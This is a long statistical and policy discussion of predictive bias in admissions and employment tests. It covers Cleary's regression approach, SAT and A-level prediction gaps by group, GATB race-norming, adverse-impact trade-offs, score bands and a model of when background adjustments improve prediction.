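Cleary's approach is still the standard one, as Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, explain. Researchers collect scores and later results for two groups. They let *G* be 0 for members of one group and 1 for members of the other, and fit

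predicted criterion = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × score + *b*₂ × *G* + *b*₃ × score × *G*

For the first group, the last two terms are zero. The second group's line differs from the first's by *b*₂ in intercept and *b*₃ in slope. To see whether these differences could be due to chance, researchers refit the equation without *b*₃, then without *b*₂ as well, and check how much worse the simpler versions fit. If the slopes differ, the gap between the lines changes with the score, so *b*₂ gives the gap only at a score of zero.

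Another method is to fit one line to all students and average each group's errors (actual minus predicted results). A negative average means overprediction. Because the errors average zero across all students, overprediction for one group implies underprediction for another, though not necessarily by the same amount. If a tenth of the students earn grades 0.2 of a point lower than others with the same scores, and both groups have the same average score, the common line overpredicts the small group's grades by 0.18 and underpredicts the large group's by only 0.02.

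Studies of college grades usually compare groups within each college. Cleary noted that earlier work had treated a given grade average as equal at every college, although able students often attend colleges where good grades are harder to earn.

### SAT scores and college grades

Cleary's samples were small. At one of the two eastern colleges, the study identified 148 Black students among about 10,000. The later studies use the College Board's records and are thousands of times larger. *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions* (Mattern and Patterson, 2013) examined more than 475,000 students who entered college between 2006 and 2008, using SAT scores and high school grades together to predict first-year grades. The common equation overpredicted the grades of Black and Hispanic students and underpredicted women's.

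They called the differences minimal. Allowing the groups to have different intercepts explained an extra 0.4% to 3.2% of the variation in grades, and different slopes explained 0.1% to 1.3%, depending on the groups and the statistical corrections. These percentages can make a gap look smaller than it is, because they also depend on group size. If one student in ten belongs to a group whose grades average a quarter of a standard deviation below the forecast for everyone else, group membership explains only about 0.6% of the variation.

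In the College Board report *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis for the redesigned SAT with 223,858 students who entered 171 colleges in 2017. The table gives their validity coefficients for first-year grades, corrected because enrolled students' scores vary less than those of all test takers.

| Group | SAT | High school grades | Both together |
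|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Men | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Asian | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| White | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Hispanic | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| A parent has a graduate degree | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| No parent finished high school | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Both measures predict somewhat less well for Black and Hispanic students and for those whose parents have little education. When selection is strict, weaker prediction puts a group at a disadvantage under Cleary's rule, as Cole's examples showed. But these groups also do worse than the common equation predicts. Marini and colleagues found this overprediction for under-represented minorities, men and students with less educated parents.

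SAT scores alone underpredicted women's first-year grades by 0.10 to 0.13 of a grade point, and high school grades alone underpredicted them by 0.06. Since 57% of the students were women, the SAT must have overpredicted men's grades by roughly 0.13 to 0.17. By contrast, in the earlier research that Marini and colleagues review, predictions from high school grades alone often overestimate Black and Hispanic students' results by more than predictions that also use test scores. A college that stops using the SAT may therefore predict women's grades more accurately but Black students' grades less accurately.

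National averages can also hide differences between colleges. Aguinis and Culpepper (2023), in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, reanalysed the 2006–2008 data, treating each entering class at each college as a separate sample. An equation with different slopes and intercepts for the two groups fitted best in all 247 comparisons of Black and white students and all 264 of Hispanic and white students, even after a penalty for its extra terms. This is good evidence that the groups' prediction lines differ, but it doesn't show that the differences are large. Their 2016 analysis of the same data found that the differences varied between colleges by more than sample sizes and similar statistical artifacts could explain. Dahlke and Sackett (2022) disputed the 2016 conclusions. They measured the size of the prediction errors and concluded that the errors are small and usually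 overpredict the performance of under-represented groups.

### Ivy-Plus colleges

The most selective colleges are a useful place to test this because their applicants often have very unequal schooling. In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) used admissions records and transcripts from several of the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges (the Ivy League, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). Their data cover 14,620 students who entered between 2017 and 2023, excluding 2020 because of the pandemic. They converted ACT scores to the SAT scale, which has a maximum of 1600.

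SAT scores predicted first-year grades much better than high school grades did. Among students with the same recorded background and high school grades, those who scored 100 points higher on the SAT had first-year averages about 0.11 of a grade point higher. Having a high school average of 4.0 instead of 3.2 was associated with an increase of less than 0.1.

Friedman and colleagues then fitted separate lines for four disadvantaged groups. The table shows how far each group's average grades were above or below those of other students with the same score.

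| Group | Gap at 1300 | Gap at 1400 | Gap at 1500 | Gain per 100 points, group / others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a less advantaged high school | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.10 / 0.12 |
| From a low-income family | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.06 | 0.09 / 0.11 |
| First generation in college | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.08 / 0.11 |
| Under-represented minority | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.10 / 0.11 |

If the SAT concealed the ability of disadvantaged students, they should do better in college than other students with the same score. None of the four groups did. The gap at 1400 for students from less advantaged high schools is small enough to be due to chance, but the other three gaps are not. Friedman and colleagues conclude that the scores have "no calibration bias", by which they mean no bias against these groups. Under Cleary's definition, consistent errors in either direction are bias, so the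 scores are slightly biased in favor of some of these groups.

Whether the errors are small depends on the comparison. The gap for minority students is less than a quarter of the standard deviation of first-year grades (0.47), but it is as large as the effect of 100 SAT points. A minority student with 1500 could expect about the same grades as a non-minority student with 1400 and an otherwise similar record. At a score of 1400, minority students were also 10 percentage points more likely to get at least one grade of C+ or lower, which happened to 24% of all students.

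The study's design limits what the table can show about poverty. The comparisons hold other characteristics constant, so the figure for first-generation students is not the raw gap between them and other students with the same score. The "less advantaged" category includes every high school outside the most advantaged 20% in the country, and only about a quarter of the applicants come from schools in this category. The result therefore provides little evidence about students from the very poorest schools.

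Brown, Dartmouth, Harvard and several other universities have cited this research by Friedman and colleagues in decisions to require test scores again.

### Tests and job performance

In employment, the criterion is usually a supervisor's rating. By 2010 industrial psychologists regarded the question as nearly settled. Ability tests had similar slopes for Black and white workers, and where the intercepts differed, a single regression line for both groups overpredicted Black workers' performance. An employer that used that line would therefore, if anything, favor Black applicants.

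Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce argued that the standard procedure would tend to produce this result even if it were wrong. The procedure often misses real differences in slope because most studies are small. Reviews of validity studies published between 1950 and 1994 found typical samples of 68 to 113 people. Differences are also harder to detect when a study has far fewer minority than majority workers, when ratings are unreliable, and when rejected applicants are missing, which narrows the range of scores.

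Even very large studies can have this problem. In 1999, Rotundo and Sackett compared 17,020 white and 1,212 Black workers and found no significant difference in slope. The correlations between test and rating were 0.15 for white workers and 0.10 for Black workers. Aguinis and colleagues calculated that the study had only a 10% chance of detecting a difference of that size. For an 80% chance, it would have needed about 90,000 white and 32,000 Black workers, and far more reliable ratings.

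They also simulated 5,000 studies for each of 3,185,000 combinations of sample size, reliability and other conditions. In conditions typical of tests of mental ability, the procedure detected a real difference in slopes only 14% of the time on average when the difference explained 1% of the variation in performance, and 39% when it explained 4%.

For intercepts, the procedure has the opposite fault and reports differences too often. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.8 and a validity of 0.5, a fifth of the workers are from the minority, and the groups' average scores are one standard deviation apart. If performance depends on ability in the same way in both groups, the procedure should report a difference in intercepts in 5% of studies. It would report one in 12% of studies with 250 people and 46% of studies with 1,500. Measurement error causes these extra findings, in the way Kelley's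 formula describes.

This second criticism is weaker than it looks. As Kane argued in reply to Borsboom, institutions have to act on scores, so an employer's forecasts for the group really are too high even if measurement error causes this. The finding appears more often in larger samples because the gap between the observed regression lines is real.

The first criticism is more serious, but a slope difference that few studies can detect may be too small to matter. Aguinis and colleagues disagree, calculating that an employer using a common regression line in Rotundo and Sackett's data would wrongly reject about 250 of the 1,212 Black workers. However, they set the standard for acceptable performance at almost exactly the average rating. With correlations of 0.10 and 0.15, nearly all predicted ratings are close to that average, so a slight shift in the line changes many decisions even though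 it changes each worker's predicted performance very little.

Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, answered the challenge with a method that avoids the disputed test for intercepts. They calculated each group's regression line from pooled estimates of its scores, performance and validity, corrected for statistical artifacts. Ability tests still typically overpredicted Black workers' performance, in both simple and complex jobs, with or without the assumption that the slopes differed. This is the best evidence that the usual finding for Black applicants isn't just a product of the disputed test, though any bias in the performance ratings would also affect this result.

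The evidence for Hispanic applicants is less settled. As Aguinis and Culpepper recount, Berry and colleagues pooled 305 samples in 2020 and concluded that tests would often underpredict these applicants' performance. In 2023 Sackett, Zhang and Berry found overprediction in 119 studies of one widely used test battery. The answer depends on how much researchers should adjust the gap in test scores to account for employers having already selected the workers studied, and most studies do not report how employers chose them.

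### A-levels and degrees in England

English universities select mainly on A-levels, subject exams that pupils take at about 18. In 2014 the Higher Education Funding Council for England, then the universities' public funder, reported that among students who had started in 2007–08, those from state schools tended to do better at university than those from fee-paying independent schools with the same grades. A common regression line would therefore overpredict the results of independent-school entrants. It would underpredict those of state-school entrants by less, because they are the large majority.

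This contrasts with the American pattern, in which a common line tends to overpredict how well disadvantaged students do. One possible explanation is that A-level grades reflect the quality of teaching as well as the pupil's ability, so a pupil who reaches a given grade with less help may have more room to improve.

The finding may not hold for recent entrants. The exam boards first awarded the A*, a grade above A, in 2010. The government later reformed the exams, and in 2020 and 2021 pupils received grades based on their teachers' assessments. These changes may have altered what a given set of grades implies about pupils from each kind of school.

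Even the most selective universities admit students with a range of grades, which makes the comparison easier. *Admissions in Context* (Boliver, Crawford and colleagues, 2017) used national records to study English students who entered 25 leading universities in England between 2004–05 and 2012–13. Although 85% of students at leading universities were on courses that required at least ABB, as many as one in five students from neighborhoods with high university attendance had BBC or less. Students who had received free school meals, which go to children from poor families, had results one grade lower on average than other students. For other measures of disadvantage, the difference was sometimes only a quarter of a grade.

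So there is enough overlap to compare students with equal grades at these universities. But Boliver and colleagues measured disadvantage by free school meals, neighborhood, parents' education and the school's exam results, which do not separate state from independent schools. Many state-school pupils come from prosperous families, so evidence about disadvantaged pupils cannot replace evidence about state-school pupils, or vice versa.

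### Results for people who were never admitted

All these studies have outcome data only for people whom an institution selected. This *range restriction* lowers validity coefficients. If a test has a coefficient of 0.5 among all applicants and a college takes the top 20% by score, the coefficient among its students is only about 0.26. The prediction line does not change if it is straight and the college selects only on the score.

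However, colleges also consider essays, references and interviews, which can shift the regression line because students admitted with low scores were usually impressive in other ways. Friedman and colleagues point out that this does not affect their comparison of groups if such strengths are related to scores in the same way in every group. That condition fails if a college applies different standards to different groups.

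Suppose a college adds each applicant's test score to a rating of the rest of the application. Both are measured in standard deviations, and they are unrelated to each other. The college admits members of one group with a total of at least 2 and members of another with a total of at least 1. Among admitted students with a test score of 1, ratings in the first group are at least 1 and average 1.53, while ratings in the second group are at least 0 and average 0.80. If each point on the rating raises college results by 0.3 of a standard deviation, the second group's results will average about 0.22 of a standard deviation lower than the first group's at that test score. The test appears to overpredict the second group's results, although it would predict equally well for both groups if the college admitted everyone.

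Most of the American data come from years when colleges could consider race in admissions, so part of the overprediction for minority students may have arisen in this way. Friedman and colleagues reduced the problem by holding high school grades and several other characteristics constant, but they could not observe everything that admissions officers saw.

### What the grades and ratings measure

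The grades used to check a test's predictions can be biased too. If lecturers marked one group 0.1 of a grade point too low, an accurate test would seem to overpredict that group's grades by 0.1, which is about the size of the gap for minority students at the Ivy-Plus colleges. Friedman and colleagues assume that colleges judge students without the bias that critics suspect in the test, but their data cannot confirm this. A group might also earn lower grades because its members do more paid work or feel less at home at the college. The grades would then be accurate, but the college could be partly responsible for them.

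The danger is probably greater at work, where the criterion may be a single supervisor's opinion. *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* instead used objective measures of performance for 972 employees at a clothing manufacturer. The test predicted performance better for Black than for white employees, and a common cutoff would have underpredicted the performance of Black applicants. One company's results cannot overturn the pooled evidence, but they are what one would expect if biased ratings had produced some of the overprediction elsewhere.

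Grades also depend on which courses students take. Suppose grades average 2.8 in science courses and 3.2 in other courses, and everyone earns the average for their course. If half the men and a quarter of the women take science, the men's average is 3.0 and the women's is 3.1. With equal numbers of men and women, a test that predicted performance perfectly within each course would seem to underpredict women's grades by 0.05 of a grade point, a little under half of the SAT's error.

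Cleary anticipated this problem and compared Black students with white students in the same curriculum and year, and with a random sample of white students. Most large later studies use the average of all first-year grades. Friedman and colleagues allow for differences between colleges and years, but not between courses. The problem is greater for British degrees because students usually choose their subject before they apply, and an upper-second-class degree in physics from one university may not represent the same achievement as one in history from another.

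In the American college studies, the average errors are mostly one or two tenths of a grade point, so the tests often predict about equally well for different groups. The direction of the errors follows no general rule. The SAT underpredicts women's grades and overpredicts those of men and Black students, while A-levels have overpredicted how well pupils from independent schools do at university. An institution correcting its forecasts therefore cannot safely use a correction calculated for another country, group or kind of score.

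## What does it cost to bring selection rates closer together?

An institution that brings two groups' selection rates closer together usually gives up some predicted performance. The size of the loss depends on how strict the selection is, how well the test predicts and which method the institution uses.

### Strict cutoffs magnify a gap in averages

Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and one group averages one standard deviation (SD) lower. Aguinis and Smith calculate the ratio of the groups' selection rates by comparing the areas under the two curves above the cutoff. Their method gives the following figures for this gap.

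| Selection rate, higher-scoring group | Selection rate, lower-scoring group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 16% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 3.3% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.04 |

The gap in averages is the same in every row. The ratio falls because a bell curve thins out ever faster away from its center, and every cutoff is one SD further out for the lower-scoring group. A highly selective employer therefore has a much lower ratio than a less selective one with the same test and applicants.

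Rejection rates follow the opposite pattern. The lower-scoring group's rejection rate is almost four times the other group's in the first row (39% versus 10%), and the two rates are nearly equal in the last row.

An employer using this test would have to select about 96% of the higher-scoring group to reach a ratio of 0.8, the threshold in the US four-fifths rule. If it selected only 20% of that group, it could reach the same ratio only if the gap in average scores were no larger than about 0.15 SD.

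### The cost in Cole's Case B

In Case B, the common cutoff of 0.71 fills the 100 places, and the last applicant admitted from either group has a 66% chance of success. Equalizing selection rates changes the cutoffs to −0.16 for the minority and 0.84 for the majority. The last applicant admitted then has about a 46% chance of success in the minority and 69% in the majority.

Despite this difference of 23 percentage points, equal selection rates reduce the success rate among everyone selected only from 76.3% to 74.3%, or two fewer successes per 100 places. Cole also noted that overall success rates differed little between the rules.

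The loss is small because 84 of the 100 places go to the same people either way. The 16 majority applicants who lose their places scored between 0.71 and 0.84, and 67% of them would have succeeded. The 16 minority applicants who replace them scored between −0.16 and 0.71. Most are more likely to succeed than the lowest scorer among them, and 55% of the group succeed.

loss = 16 × (0.67 − 0.55) ≈ 2 successes

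If the institution filled its places by lottery, about 46% of those selected would succeed. Using the test raises that rate by 30 percentage points under a common cutoff and by 28 under equal selection rates.

The loss in average criterion results is proportional to the test's validity. Equal selection rates lower the average test score of those selected from 1.29 to 1.20, which on the prediction line is a loss of 0.09 SD times the validity coefficient. At a coefficient of 0.5, that is about 0.045 SD, or 6% of what the test adds over a lottery. The loss also depends on the minority's share of the applicants. If half of them were from the minority instead of a fifth, it would be about 11% of what the test adds.

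These averages describe only the effect on the institution. The 16 majority applicants each lose a place, and the selected minority applicants fail almost twice as often as the selected majority applicants.

### Score adjustment in US job referrals

The US Employment Service tried to equalize selection rates in the 1980s. It supplied state employment offices with the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which they could use to choose job seekers to refer to employers. *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (Gottfredson, 1994) reports that the service had concluded by 1980 that the GATB predicted performance in almost every job. But the service feared that employers would avoid the test because Black applicants scored on average about one SD below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half an SD below.

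The service therefore ranked applicants within their own groups. An office gave each applicant a score for each of five job families, weighting cognitive, perceptual and motor skills differently for each family. It then converted each score into a percentile among workers in the applicant's group (Black, Hispanic or "other"). For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became the 79th percentile for a Black applicant, the 62nd for a Hispanic applicant and the 38th for anyone else. Offices referred applicants in order of these percentiles and gave employers the percentiles without the applicant's group or the size of the adjustment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*, about 30 state agencies used the GATB to evaluate about 600,000 applicants a year.

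In 1986 the Justice Department threatened to sue over what it regarded as discrimination against white applicants. The two departments agreed not to expand the scheme until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had studied it. The committee published its conclusions in 1989 in the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*. It put the GATB's average validity at 0.30 and found no bias against Black workers in Cleary's sense. If anything, a common prediction line slightly overpredicted their performance. The committee still recommended adjusting scores, and used a study of 136 carpenters to explain why.

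| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers who passed the test | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| Poor workers among those who passed | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

Someone concerned with accurate prediction will focus on the last row, where the test seems too generous to Black carpenters. The committee gave more weight to the first row, which corresponds to Cole's equal opportunity rule. It argued that a test's inaccuracy should not fall most heavily on groups "already burdened by the effects of past and present discrimination". That argument is a moral premise, and the carpenter data are compatible with either view.

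The committee also argued that adjusting scores would reduce predictive validity only slightly. It considered a test with a validity of 0.2 in each group, a 0.9 SD gap between the groups' average scores, and an office that referred 20% of majority applicants. Ranking everyone by raw score would refer only 4% of minority applicants. Ranking by within-group percentile would refer 20%, and the correlation between score and performance in the whole pool would fall only from 0.22 to 0.20. The committee judged the effect of raw scores on minority applicants "out of all proportion to the gains in expected job performance". If the GATB did overpredict Black workers' performance, the correlation would fall further, from 0.23 to 0.18. The committee conceded that, in that case, an employer with 10 or 20 good candidates for each job would lose considerably more.

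It also described a smaller adjustment that would give equally good workers the same average score in every group:

points added to each minority score = (1 − validity²) × gap in average scores

At a validity of 0.3, this closes 91% of the gap, so it hardly differs from within-group scoring. At 0.8 it would close 36% of the gap, and with a perfect test it would close none of it.

The committee criticized the service for giving applicants percentiles without telling them about the separate groups, which it called deceptive. It wanted employers to also see each applicant's chance of being a better-than-average worker. With a validity of 0.3, that chance is 38% for someone at the 16th percentile of all applicants and 62% for someone at the 84th, so applicants' chances differ much less than their percentiles do. The committee also suggested that offices consider referring everyone who qualified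 on either the raw or the adjusted ranking. Nobody would then lose a referral, but employers would have to choose among more people for the same jobs.

Another fault was that the service had calculated its percentiles from workers in earlier studies, not from applicants. When the committee applied the adjustment to workers in 72 jobs, with cutoffs that accepted half of the non-minority workers, the median acceptance rate for minority workers was 55%. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) found a similar difficulty with machine learning software that sets separate cutoffs to equalize selection rates. The software narrowed 9 of the 14 gaps that had been above 20 percentage points, but widened 3 of the 4 that had been below 5. Some of the failures disappeared when Narla set the cutoffs on separate data or left out very small groups.

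Gottfredson, one of the committee's sharpest critics, objected that it had counted only the errors that supported its case. In the carpenters' data, an adjustment that gave good workers of both races about the same chance of passing would reduce the number of good Black workers who failed from 8 to 2. By Gottfredson's estimate, it would also raise the number of poor Black workers who passed from 5 to 17, so that 55% of the Black carpenters who passed would be poor workers. This is a real drawback, but the example is extreme. The study included only 45 Black carpenters, and supervisors had rated 36% of them as good workers, compared with 78% of the white carpenters.

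A second objection is that the adjustment gave nothing to white low scorers, although the committee itself stressed that a test wrongly rejects low scorers of every race. The first minority applicants to gain from the adjustment were those with the highest scores. Gottfredson also thought that the committee had presented a political preference as a scientific finding.

Congress banned such adjustments in 1991. The Labor Department ended within-group scoring that December, according to a summary that Uhalde (1993), a department official, sent to the academy.

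### Newer estimates for cognitive tests

Gottfredson had also complained that the committee underestimated the GATB's validity by not correcting for the narrow range of scores among people who already have jobs. At the time, many psychologists put the validity of cognitive tests at about 0.5. At that level, an employer would lose a great deal by giving up the tests.

In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain why that estimate was too high. Earlier researchers took their corrections from studies that tested applicants before hiring, where the range of scores can narrow sharply, and applied them to all studies. But about 80% of studies tested current employees, whom employers had mostly chosen by other means, so their scores needed little correction. Without this mistake, the estimate falls from 0.51 to 0.31, almost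 exactly the committee's figure. In 113 studies from this century, the average is 0.23, possibly because fewer jobs are in manufacturing and more depend on teamwork.

The table gives some of the revised estimates. The last column assumes bell curves with equal spreads and a cutoff that selects 20% of white applicants.

| Method | Validity | White–Black gap (SD) | Black applicants selected |
|---|---|---|---|
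| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.23 | 14% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.54 | 8% |
| Biographical questionnaire | 0.38 | 0.33 | 12% |
| Sample of the work | 0.33 | 0.67 | 7% |
| Cognitive test | 0.31 | 0.79 | 5% |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 0.10 | 17% |

The cognitive test has the largest gap but no longer the highest validity, so removing it now lowers predictive validity much less. Sackett and colleagues combined six methods, weighted to best predict performance. Removing the cognitive test lowered the combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones.

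*Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* (Berry, Lievens and colleagues, 2024) likewise finds that leaving out cognitive tests generally has little or no effect on validity and substantially narrows the gap in selection rates. But it finds that employers still have to give up some validity to reach a ratio of 0.8. In the table, only the integrity test reaches that ratio on its own.

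Average validity is an uncertain guide for any one employer. For structured interviews, validity ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings. Other psychologists dispute the new estimates, arguing that the range of scores can also be substantially restricted among current employees. Sackett and colleagues reply that this happens only if employers were very selective and used a hiring method closely related to the test, which they consider implausible for most studies.

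The findings also do not apply to universities, because they concern overall job performance. Cognitive ability is still the best available predictor of success in long training courses. The SAT's validity coefficients for first-year grades are around 0.5, so a university that drops it may lose more predictive accuracy than an employer that drops a cognitive test.

### Weighting several predictors

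An employer that uses several methods can also change how much weight each one gets. Suppose it combines the cognitive test and the structured interview from the table, and their scores correlate at 0.2.

| Weight on cognitive test | Validity | Gap (SD) | Black applicants selected, if 20% of white applicants are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.31 | 0.79 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.66 | 7% |
| 39% | 0.48 | 0.57 | 8% |
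| 20% | 0.46 | 0.40 | 11% |
| 0% | 0.42 | 0.23 | 14% |

An employer has no reason to choose either of the first two rows, because a weight of 39% gives both higher validity and a smaller gap. Below 39%, each reduction in the gap lowers validity. The remaining combinations form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options where an employer cannot improve validity or the gap without worsening the other. The frontier shows the trade-off, but the employer must decide how much validity to give up for a smaller gap, as with Darlington's *k*.

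The first steps toward equal selection rates lower validity only slightly. Reducing the cognitive test's weight from 39% to 20% lowers validity by about 0.02 and raises the selection rate of Black applicants from 8% to 11%. Under the old estimates, both methods had a validity of 0.51, the best weights were equal, and removing the test would have lowered validity from 0.66 to 0.51.

The best weights also depend on the criterion. *Criterion-Based Approach to Reducing Adverse Impact in College Admissions* used data on 836 students at 10 American universities. The share of each group admitted changed meaningfully when the weights reflected aspects of performance other than first-year grades and the predictors included noncognitive measures. A university that values leadership, for example, has a good reason to choose weights that reflect it, but a university that picks a criterion because it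 produces the desired shares is hiding that preference in the weights.

Test developers can also choose questions on which groups differ least. Illinois adopted this method for its insurance licensing exams after a lawsuit by the Golden Rule Insurance Company. The National Academies committee reported that the method reduced the score gap only modestly. It can also make a test less reliable, because the groups differ least on very easy and very hard questions, which do little to distinguish between people of average ability.

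### Score bands and lotteries

Some psychologists have proposed *score bands*, which treat applicants as tied unless their scores differ by more than measurement error could easily explain. At the usual 95% level,

width of band in SDs = 1.96 × √2 × √(1 − reliability)

At a reliability of 0.88, the band is 0.96 SD wide, about the size of the Black–white gap on many cognitive tests. Less reliable tests have wider bands.

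Suppose the test in Case B has this reliability, and the highest score is 3. The first two bands go down to 1.08 and contain 58 applicants, who are all selected. The other 42 places go to some of the 136 applicants in the next band, between 0.12 and 1.08. If the institution draws lots among them, it selects 5.4% of the minority, compared with 4.5% under the common cutoff. If it takes all the minority applicants in the band and then the highest-scoring majority applicants, it selects 13% of the minority. Most of the increase therefore comes from the preference for minority applicants. The people selected this way are almost the same as under Thorndike's constant ratio rule.

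Gottfredson notes that banding largely removes the difference in selection rates only when it combines such a preference with a band that slides down whenever the top scorer gets a place. Gottfredson's main objection is that failing to prove a difference between two applicants does not make them equally good prospects. In the last band of Case B, for example, applicants at the top have a 73% chance of success and those at the bottom have a 53% chance.

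A *lottery above a minimum score* uses no information about group membership. Before the 1980s scheme, employment offices referred applicants at random from those who scored above a low minimum on the GATB. The table compares this method with the others in Case B.

| How the institution fills its places | Minority selected | Majority selected | Success rate among the selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cutoff | 4.5% | 23.9% | 76% |
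| Separate cutoffs with equal selection rates | 20% | 20% | 74% |
| Bands, with lots drawn in the last band | 5.4% | 23.7% | 73% |
| Minimum score of 0, then a lottery | 7.3% | 23.2% | 66% |
| Minimum score of −1, then a lottery | 12.9% | 21.8% | 54% |
| Lottery among all applicants | 20% | 20% | 46% |

The National Academies committee found the same weakness in the GATB lotteries. In its example, the correlation with performance fell from 0.22 to 0.13 or 0.09, depending on the minimum score, and the referral rates remained very unequal. A lottery makes more sense where everyone above the minimum would do about equally well, but in Case B higher scorers are much more likely to succeed. There, a lottery with a minimum score of 0 admits about 3 more minority applicants and results in ten fewer successes, whereas separate cutoffs admit about 16 more and result in two fewer successes.

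## When does adjusting a score for background improve prediction?

An institution may raise a disadvantaged applicant's score or lower the entry requirement because the adjusted score predicts the applicant's results better than the raw one. It may also do so for another reason, such as widening access or making up for past injustice, and accept less accurate predictions.

People who defend adjustments often give both reasons. In *Fair access means admitting more applicants with lower grades*, Gorard, Boliver and Siddiqui argue that the most disadvantaged applicants' grades generally do not reflect their potential, which is the first reason, and that selective English universities can't meet their access targets without lower entry requirements for disadvantaged applicants, which is the second. In their data, students who entered the most selective universities with BCC at A-level had more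 than an 80% chance of completing a degree. This suggests that lower requirements would do little harm, but not that disadvantaged students do better than others with the same grades, as the first reason requires.

### A model with three gaps

Suppose disadvantaged applicants differ from others in three ways, all measured in points on the test:

- Their average ability is *D* points lower.
- Their scores are *d* points lower than those of equally able applicants.
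- Their later performance is *g* points lower than that of equally able students, for example because they have to do more paid work.

Ability here means how well someone could do the course at the time of applying, so *D* may itself result from poor schooling. Let *r* be the test's reliability, the same in both groups, and *M* the other applicants' average ability. For someone from the other group with a score of *s*, Kelley's formula gives

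estimated ability = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *M*

A disadvantaged applicant with the same score would have scored *s* + *d* without the handicap, and belongs to a group with an average ability of *M* − *D*. The estimate is therefore

estimated ability = *r* × (*s* + *d*) + (1 − *r*) × (*M* − *D*)

Subtracting the first estimate from the second removes *s* and *M*, and leaves *r* × *d* − (1 − *r*) × *D*. Later performance is a further *g* points lower, so

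difference in forecasts = *r* × *d* − (1 − *r*) × *D* − *g*

The disadvantaged applicant has the better forecast only if *r* × *d* is greater than (1 − *r*) × *D* + *g*.

In this example, reliability is 0.8, the ability gap (*D*) is 50 points and the handicap on the test (*d*) is 30 points. If the handicap disappears after admission, *g* is 0 and the forecast for a disadvantaged applicant is 24 − 10 = 14 points higher than for others with the same score. If *g* is 20, the forecast is 6 points lower. The table gives the difference for other values, with *D* and *d* unchanged.

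| Reliability | *g* = 0 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 20 | *g* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +22 | +12 | +2 | −8 |
| 0.8 | +14 | +4 | −6 | −16 |
| 0.7 | +6 | −4 | −14 | −24 |
| 0.6 | −2 | −12 | −22 | −32 |

Even when the forecast is higher for disadvantaged applicants, the bonus that makes it accurate is smaller than the handicap. Each extra point on the test raises the forecast by only 0.8 points, so a difference of 14 calls for a bonus of 14 ÷ 0.8 = 17.5 points. Adding back all 30 points would make forecasts for disadvantaged applicants 10 points too high. An institution might still choose to do so, but only the second kind of reason could justify the last 12.5 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 100 and a validity coefficient of 0.5, a bonus of 17.5 points corresponds to only about 0.09 of a standard deviation on the criterion.

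### Handicaps that persist

If the handicap lowers later performance as much as it lowered the score, *g* equals *d* and the difference becomes

−(1 − *r*) × (*D* + *d*)

With the figures above, this is −0.2 × 80 = −16 points. The sum *D* + *d* is the gap between the groups' average scores. If the disadvantaged group has the lower average score, an upward adjustment for a handicap that persists in full never improves prediction. With a perfectly reliable test, the difference would be zero.

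The general condition can also take a simpler form:

*d* − *g* > (1 − *r*) × gap in average scores

Adjusting a score upward improves prediction only if the part of the handicap that disappears after admission exceeds a fixed share of the score gap. Here that share is 16 points, so more than 16 of the handicap's 30 points must disappear.

Test anxiety is a possible example of a persistent handicap. Wicherts and Zand Scholten (2010), in *Test anxiety and the validity of cognitive tests*, distinguish two explanations of why anxious people score lower. Anxiety may lower the scores of people who are just as able as others (*d*), or less able people may be more anxious (*D*). In the first case, the test underrates anxious people's ability, but if anxiety also lowers their college grades, this makes the test a better predictor of those grades. For example, if ability correlates at 0.8 with test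 scores and 0.625 with grades, the validity coefficient is 0.5 when anxiety has no effect. It rises to 0.59 if anxiety is unrelated to ability but correlates at −0.3 with both test scores and grades.

*Latent Ability* describes the opposite case, in which the handicap disappears. Its two meta-analyses, covering 18,976 students in five countries, examine the psychological pressure that negative stereotypes can put on minority students and on women in quantitative subjects. Where conditions reduced that pressure, stereotyped students did better than others with the same past results. But ordinary colleges may not provide such conditions. The American studies of college grades mostly find that Black and Hispanic students do somewhat worse than others with the same scores.

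### Cleary's rule before and after an adjustment

The same bonus can make a test satisfy Cleary's rule at one university and violate it at another. Suppose two universities each add 17.5 points to disadvantaged applicants' scores and differ only in *g*. At the first, *g* is 0. Without the bonus, the other applicants' prediction line would underpredict disadvantaged students' performance by 14 points, and with it the two groups' lines coincide. At the second, *g* is 20. There, the other applicants' line overpredicts disadvantaged students' performance by 6 points without the bonus and by 20 points with it.

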